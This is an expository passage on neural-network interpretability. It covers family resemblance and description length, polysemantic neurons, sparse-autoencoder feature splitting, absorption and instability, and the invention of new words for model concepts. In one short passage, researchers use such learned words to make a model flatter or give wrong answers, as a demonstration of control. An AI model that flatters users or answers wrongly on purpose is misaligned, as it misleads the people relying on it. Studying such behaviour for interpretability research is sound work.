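Testing rival conditions against each other assumes that one of them is right. For some features, the only correct condition may be a list of the inputs that activate them. Philosophers and psychologists have raised the same possibility about ordinary human concepts.

### Family resemblance and typicality

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what board games, card games, ball games and athletic contests have in common. Many games have winners and losers, but a child throwing a ball against a wall does not win or lose. Some games need skill and others only luck. Wittgenstein concluded that no property is common to all games. He compared games to a family in which some members share a build, others an eye colour and others a way of walking.

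Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis tested this idea in *Family Resemblances* (1975). They asked people to list the attributes of 20 members of each of six categories, including vehicles, fruit and furniture. Hardly any attributes belonged to all 20 members of a category. The five most typical vehicles, such as cars and trucks, shared 36 attributes, while the five least typical, such as wheelbarrows and elevators, shared two. The more attributes an item shared with other members of its category, the more typical people considered it.

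Typicality alone does not show that a concept lacks a definition. *What Some Concepts Might Not Be* (Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman, 1983) found that people rate 4 as a better example of an even number than 34, although they know both are equally even.

A condition can also cover members that share no single property. "At least five of these nine properties" is an M-of-N rule of the kind Towell and Shavlik extracted from networks, and it describes a family resemblance in a checkable form. A condition can also be a disjunction, which joins alternatives with "or". Wittgenstein anticipated this reply and dismissed it as playing with words. His objection is fair if each alternative covers only one game, because the disjunction is then just a list, but a disjunction whose alternatives each cover hundreds of games is much more informative than a list.

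### Counting bits

The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, makes this difference measurable. It compares descriptions by the number of bits needed to write them down:

total = bits for the condition + bits for its exceptions

An exception is an input on which the condition and the feature disagree, in either direction. Suppose a feature fires on 50 of 1,000 inputs. Listing which 50 takes log₂ C(1000, 50) bits, or about 282, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The table compares this list with a 30-bit condition.

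| Description | Condition | Exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of the 50 inputs | none | 282 bits | 282 bits |
| Condition with 5 exceptions | 30 bits | 43 bits | 73 bits |
| Condition with 45 exceptions | 30 bits | 261 bits | 291 bits |

The condition beats the list as long as it has no more than 43 exceptions.

Thirty bits is a realistic length for a short formula, since specifying a formula of three labels from Mu and Andreas's 1,105 takes about 33 bits. Adding an alternative with "or" adds about 12 bits, while removing an exception from a list of 50 saves a little over four. A new alternative therefore shortens the whole description if it covers at least three inputs on which the feature fires and none on which it doesn't. A rule that requires five of nine properties from the same vocabulary takes about 94 bits and can have up to 29 exceptions before the list becomes shorter.

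Very few possible features have a short condition. There are fewer than 2³¹ conditions of up to 30 bits and about 2⁴³ ways to choose up to five exceptions, so together they can describe fewer than 2⁷⁴ of the 2²⁸² possible sets of 50 inputs. A set chosen at random would almost never have a short condition, so if many features of a trained network do have one, it is because of what the network has learned.

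The comparison also depends on the number of inputs, because the condition is written only once while the list and the exceptions grow with the sample. With 10,000 inputs and the same rates, the list takes about 2,860 bits. The condition that was wrong on 45 inputs in 1,000 now takes about 2,670 bits, which is less than 7% shorter than the list. The condition with 5 exceptions in 1,000 saves 83%. The size of the saving is therefore more informative than whether there is one.

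A richer vocabulary can shorten some descriptions, as it did for extracted rules. But some features would still have no short description in any ordinary vocabulary. In Henighan and colleagues' toy network, for example, some directions each stood for one random training input.

### Neurons that respond to several things

A polysemantic neuron can still have a fairly short description. If it responds to two unrelated concepts, each with a 30-bit condition, the description takes 60 bits plus exceptions. This would cover many of the 31% of neurons that Mu and Andreas judged polysemantic. Other early results were much worse. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron in Anthropic's 2023 study of a small language model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis. OpenAI's study that year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

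Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat the set of inputs that activate a neuron as a concept in its own right. On this view, a neuron is polysemantic only relative to human vocabulary, because people need several words to describe that one set.

A neuron with no short condition may also help define a set that has one. In a common type of SAE, each feature divides activation space with a flat boundary and fires on one side of it. Requiring several features to fire at once selects a smaller region. In artificial data where one cluster was surrounded by others, the best single feature matched that cluster with an F1 score of 0.41, and seven features together scored 0.89. For photographs of tench, a kind of fish, combining five features raised the score from 0.45 to 0.77.

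This approach cannot separate a concept from other things that lie between its members, no matter how many features it uses. Any region cut out by flat boundaries that contains all the members also contains everything between them.

### SAE features that split or leave gaps

Researchers developed SAEs partly to replace polysemantic neurons with features that have one meaning each. But as an SAE gets more features, a general feature can split into narrower ones, such as "mathematics" into "algebra" and "geometry". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this splitting in *A is for Absorption* using an exactly defined property, the first letter of a word. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about 16,000 features, one feature fired on words beginning with a lowercase "l" and another on words beginning with a capital "L". Where features had split like this, using both to predict the first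 letter typically gave an F1 score 0.05 to 0.1 higher than using one.

Splitting doesn't make features harder to describe, since both halves of "starts with L" have short conditions. But because of splitting, the size of the SAE partly determines which concepts get their own feature.

Absorption is more troublesome. Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". A separate feature for the word "short" fired instead. The "short" feature's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the first feature's was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of information about the letter. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" feature, the feature no longer significantly affected how the model spelled the word.

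This happens because SAEs are trained to use few features at a time. In one of Chanin and colleagues' simulations, a general feature was present in 25% of inputs and a specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. For these two features, an SAE that represented both faithfully would average 0.30 active features per input. The trained SAE instead switched off the general feature whenever the specific one was present, and the specific feature supplied both directions. This takes only 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 active features per input and reconstructs the input equally well. The general feature's condition therefore becomes "general but not specific".

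Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested. *SAEBench* (2025) added a measure of partial absorption, because the original measure missed cases that were visible on inspection. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that an inactive feature does not show that the information is absent.

Zhang and colleagues doubt that these features represent first letters at all. In 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, they looked for the most specific feature that fired on at least 70% of the words and word pieces beginning with each letter. Only 5% of these features closely matched their letter. The feature for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", so its meaning may be closer to "b near the start". The best rule the researchers found for this feature scored 0.93 on held-out examples but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary.

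In one of the SAEs, the feature for "s" missed 682 tokens that begin with the letter. Another feature, which responds to fragments containing "st", covered 306 of them but also fired on "estanding". About half the tokens that activated such absorbing features did not begin with the letter. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe absorption as an overlap between the model's own concepts, which needn't form a hierarchy. Listing the 682 exceptions among the roughly 169,000 tokens in the study would take about 6,400 bits, so even a long phrase that accounted for many of them would be worth adding to the description.

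### Different features from the same data

An SAE starts training from random weights, which shouldn't matter much if it discovers the concepts a network really uses. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if the other SAE had a counterpart with similar directions for both reading and writing activations (a cosine of at least 0.7). Only 30% of features were shared between SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, and 42% between smaller SAEs trained on Pythia 160M. Even when they compared nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the others.

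Some of the unshared features had accurate descriptions. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 in a detection test. Its closest counterpart in the other SAE fired on short groups of characters inside longer words. A good description therefore doesn't show that another training run would find the same feature.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with about 16,000 features, and on average a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features reappeared in nearly all runs or nearly none. The figure is higher partly because they used a looser criterion, which compared only the writing directions, and probably also because their SAEs were smaller. Paulo and Belrose found that larger SAEs agree less.

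Switching off the features that rarely reappeared did less damage to the model's predictions than switching off stable ones, even with four switched off for every stable feature to compensate for their firing less often. Descriptions of the features that rarely reappeared mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features. These features are therefore not necessarily hard to describe, since "contains this string" is a very short condition.

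As a group, the unstable features covered much the same part of activation space in every run. The SAEs seem to have divided that region along different axes. When this happens, a correct description of one feature partly describes how its SAE divided the region.

Researchers also cannot rely on the usual technical measures, such as sparsity and reconstruction quality, to choose an SAE whose features are easy to describe. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested SAEs for image networks and found that these measures did not correlate with how well a language model could predict a feature's activations from its description.

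### How clean are single neurons?

In autumn 2026, several researchers argued that neurons themselves are easier to describe than the 2023 results suggested. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive or negative activations) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. These figures depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also fires weakly on other voyages and steam engines.

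Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually starts responding to related inputs during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". This is a family resemblance in Wittgenstein's sense, because each input is related to the one before, but the last is not directly related to the first. Knowing this history can help someone understand the neuron, but they still need to list three alternatives to say when it fires.

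Tigges and colleagues tested descriptions of neurons in a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a neuron's description, a language model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, however, and because of the base-rate problem, 95% accuracy can still leave most matches wrong for a neuron that rarely fires. In a more demanding test, agents used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token corpus. Tigges and colleagues also found that descriptions were most precise for strong activations, and they acknowledge that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

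Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts to the output on a single occasion, but the same neuron can fire for unrelated reasons on different occasions. A neuron's output may therefore have a short description even when its inputs need a long one, as with the neuron that promotes the word "John". Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, and that the many neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represent related concepts.

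Neurons also have practical uses. Arora and colleagues found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model makes verbs agree with their subjects. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, as one would expect if the conditions that activate them only approximate the human category.

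No independent group has yet confirmed the 90% estimate. inneratom-ai plans to test it and has already found a possible complication. In two models that send each token to a few specialised groups of neurons, neurons looked selective largely because the tokens had been sorted before reaching them. The model that Tigges and colleagues studied also has this design, but its sorting depends less on the token, so this explanation may not apply.

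### Concepts people have no word for

A feature may lack a short condition only because our vocabulary lacks a word for it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing words for concepts that models use but people don't. A new word could replace a 94-bit rule with a 10-bit label, although people would first have to learn what it means.

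The researchers add a new word to the model's vocabulary and train only its input vector, using examples of the behaviour the word should produce. A follow-up paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), used such words to control answer length, flattery and wrong answers. The model could also describe a new word in ordinary English. To check a description, the researchers put it into a prompt in place of the new word and measured whether it had the same effect.

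Some descriptions contained what the paper calls machine-only synonyms, words that people see as unrelated but that change the model's behaviour in a similar way, so a description can pass the test without helping a human reader. People already have words for length, flattery and wrong answers, so these experiments show that the method can attach a word to a known concept, which is easier than finding and naming an unknown one.

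In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for unknown concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. They searched for directions in its activation space that separated the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected, and kept only directions that passed two tests. First, another network trained on positions that illustrated the concept had to choose AlphaZero's moves more often in new positions. Second, the direction had to be easier to build from activations on AlphaZero's own games than from activations on human games, which suggested that people did not already know the concept.

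Four leading grandmasters first chose moves in positions that illustrated these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations in similar positions, and finally chose moves in new positions. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often after studying them than before. There were only four players, and no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so part of the improvement may have come from practice.

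If the players did learn the concepts, they learned them from examples rather than from a stated condition, as a child learns "red" from a stop sign and a red shirt. A grandmaster who has learned such a concept can tell whether it applies to a new position, but anyone else has to ask the grandmaster or run AlphaZero.
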